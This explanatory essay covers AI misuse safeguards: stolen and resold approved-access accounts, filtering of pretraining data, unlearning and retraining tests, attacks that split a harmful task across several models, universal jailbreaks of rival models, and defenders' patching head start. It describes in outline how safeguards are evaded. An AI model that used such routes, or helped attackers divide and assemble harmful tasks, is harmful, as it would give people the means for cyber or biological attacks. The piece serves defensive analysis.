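Developers have tightened their rules against credential theft. Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will forbid them at that tier, as it already does at the two higher tiers. The attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks would have needed at least three keys under the seven-day rule. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which a fake login page can't capture.

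Resale is harder to prevent than theft because the person logging in is the approved customer. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval before it uses its access for clients. Under the managed-service option, clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also keeps records of what approved users do, though some organisations are exempt. A dishonest customer could still enter someone else's request, and the developer would have to notice that it didn't fit the customer's usual work.

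Approved-user schemes thus replace the problem of jailbreaks with that of stolen accounts. A stolen approved account is more useful than most jailbreaks while it lasts, because the thief gets full-quality answers without disguising requests. But the account belongs to a named customer whom the developer can contact or cut off. Closing it ends access for everyone sharing it, whereas a published jailbreak works from any account until somebody retrains the classifier.

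The checks also require honest people to give up some privacy. Techzine notes that someone who verifies their identity with Anthropic may hand over a scan of their ID, a photo or video, and a template of the geometry of their face. People can't change their face after a breach as they would a password.

### Removing the knowledge itself

All of these measures leave the dangerous ability in the model. If the model had never learned it, no jailbreak, stolen account or stolen copy of the weights would give access to it.

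The most direct way to keep a jailbreak from extracting dangerous knowledge is to filter the pretraining data, removing documents that explain, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied this to open-weight models and concluded that filtering builds in safeguards that resist tampering. Filtering is most useful for these models because restoring missing knowledge is much harder than undoing a model's training to refuse.

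Filtering training data involves the same trade-off as using classifiers, but with different consequences. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 100,000 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 99% of these while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. It would leave 1,000 dangerous documents and delete about 10 million harmless ones. Most of the harmless documents deleted would be about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and immunology, so the model would become worse at the medical research that people hope AI will speed up, even though losing 1% of its training data would hardly affect its general ability. If the developer discovered the mistake after training, it would have to train the model on the missing material or start again.

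Someone can also paste a dangerous paper into a filtered model's prompt, or let the model look it up if it has a search tool. A model with strong general reasoning may be able to use the information. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't know what to look for, which describes the novices in most companies' biology thresholds but not an expert team.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is much less promising for hacking than for biology. A model can lack information about a particular virus and still be good at biology, but finding a vulnerability takes the same understanding of code as writing and repairing software, so removing everything useful to an attacker would leave a model that couldn't program.

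Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by training an existing model further so that it becomes worse at a chosen subject. This would cost far less than repeating pretraining with better data, and the developer could give approved researchers the original model and the public the altered one. Control of access to Mythos would then no longer depend on Fable's safeguards.

After unlearning, it is hard to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. One test is to retrain the model briefly on related material and see how quickly its scores recover. If they recover much faster than those of a model that never had the knowledge, the knowledge was still in the weights. Attackers have mostly defeated safeguards that were supposed to survive retraining, so a developer should run this test before relying on unlearning. Unlearning that fails the test could still be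 useful on a hosted service, where users can't retrain the model, as long as prompts can't bring the knowledge back either.

### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

Some critics doubt that resisting jailbreaks is worth much, because a person can divide a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, ask for them separately and combine the answers. If the safeguards are meant to allow each of these answers, this does not involve a jailbreak. The person can also send the parts to different companies' models, so that no company sees the whole project.

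*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) paired weak models with stronger ones that answered only harmless questions related to a harmful task. The pairs succeeded at the harmful tasks more often than the weak models did alone. They also did better than the strong models alone, presumably because the strong models refused many of the harmful tasks when asked directly. Testing each model separately can therefore miss a danger that exists only when someone uses them together.

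*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting a task into separate requests, rather than asking for it directly, helped attackers modestly on cybersecurity questions and more on biology questions, where developers most want their safeguards to hold.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extended this research to agents, with 253 harmful tasks divided into parts. To check that the parts looked harmless, its team showed each part on its own to three automated safety checkers. This is a fair test of safeguards that judge requests one at a time. But the team designed the tasks to be divisible, so the benchmark can't measure how many real crimes could be divided this way.

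The objection is right that blocking individual requests can't be enough, but blocking them still makes misuse harder. An attacker who splits up a task needs a person or a weaker model to divide it sensibly, recognise wrong answers and fit the pieces together. A weak model's mistakes will limit the result, while a person needs some of the expertise they wanted the strong model to supply. A jailbreak that works on the whole task spares the attacker this work, so it is still worth preventing.

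Splitting also leaves more evidence in the stored conversations, which Anthropic keeps partly to catch such attacks. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the requests across several accounts or companies, and then only shared information would reveal the pattern.

A wide safety margin also helps, because it blocks some of the harmless-looking parts of a split task. When Fable 5 sent nearly every biology question to a weaker model, it was hard to assemble anything in biology from its answers. But this also made Fable 5 less useful to students and doctors. Because users can split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, a developer has a reason to keep the margin wide even if its classifiers judge each request correctly.

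### Why protect one model if another will help?

The other objection is that attackers can use a different model. Open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, and hosted models differ greatly in how well they are protected. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for an average of $58 each, so an attacker who finds Fable 5 too difficult could use Grok 4.5 instead.

The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups of attackers that already let AI agents make some of their decisions. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards of the older open-weight models these groups use "are easy to overcome". Johnson reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw.

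Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" compared with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released at most about two months earlier. Kimi 2.5 was worse, however, at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. An open-weight model that is a few months behind on average can therefore be further behind on the tasks that matter most to an attacker.

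How much a developer gains by protecting its model depends on what else is available. Suppose we could score models from 0 to 100 on some dangerous task, and that an open-weight model scores 70, a poorly protected hosted model 80 and the best model 90. An attacker uses the best one they can get:

attacker's ability = highest score among the models they can get to help

Protecting the best model perfectly reduces the attacker's ability from 90 to 80, and protecting the second hosted model as well reduces it to 70. Protecting only the second model leaves it at 90, so that developer's safeguards achieve nothing. Each company can truthfully complain that its own safeguards are pointless as long as its competitor's are weak. This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't justify removing the safeguards from the leading model, because only that model can give attackers abilities they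 can't get elsewhere.

The score of 90 doesn't stay exclusive for long, even within one company. On two hacking tests reported by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and 81.3%, compared with 61.7% and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations in September, but by early October anybody could subscribe to Opus 5.5, which had slightly more of the same ability and was protected by its own classifiers. Each new release gives attackers another model to try to jailbreak.

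The objection is strongest for routine hacking, where public models can already do most of what a criminal needs. It is weaker for the most difficult attacks and for biological weapons, where a slightly better model might make an otherwise failing plan work. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so limits on hosted models can delay the spread of an ability but can't reverse it.

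### What a few months are worth

If restrictions only buy time, their value depends on what defenders do with it. Glasswing's partners found a great deal. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張*, gave a total of more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. (The two totals are not directly comparable, because the first covers only high-severity and critical flaws.)

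Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone repairs it. Suppose defenders have found 10,000 flaws and can repair 1,000 a month. After a six-month head start, 4,000 would still be open. If a better model found another 10,000 in that time, 14,000 would be open. Doubling the speed of repair would instead clear the original list in five months. By June, Anthropic had identified checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

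The delay seemed to help at first. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. This is some evidence that defenders had a useful head start, but weak evidence of how much of it came from restricting access, since attackers may have needed the summer to build their tools.

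The autumn attacks also showed that any head start has limits, since six more months with Mythos would not have helped an organisation that hadn't installed available updates. According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and organisations could have prevented nearly all of them with ordinary good practice. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers' tools were noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now.

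Strict limits also hinder defenders. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, so many professionals have to apply for access before they can use those models properly. Large companies have staff to prepare an application and fix what the model finds. An independent researcher can get Defense Access within days but can't apply for the tier that permits writing exploits, however good their record. Criminals using an open-weight model need no approval. David Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

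A developer can partly avoid this drawback by giving defenders the results instead of the model. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that uses its strongest models to regularly check open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. The maintainers get a list of flaws without needing an account that could be used to write exploits, so an attacker can't steal one from them. The list would still be valuable to an attacker until the flaws are fixed, and many of the people who have to fix them are volunteers.
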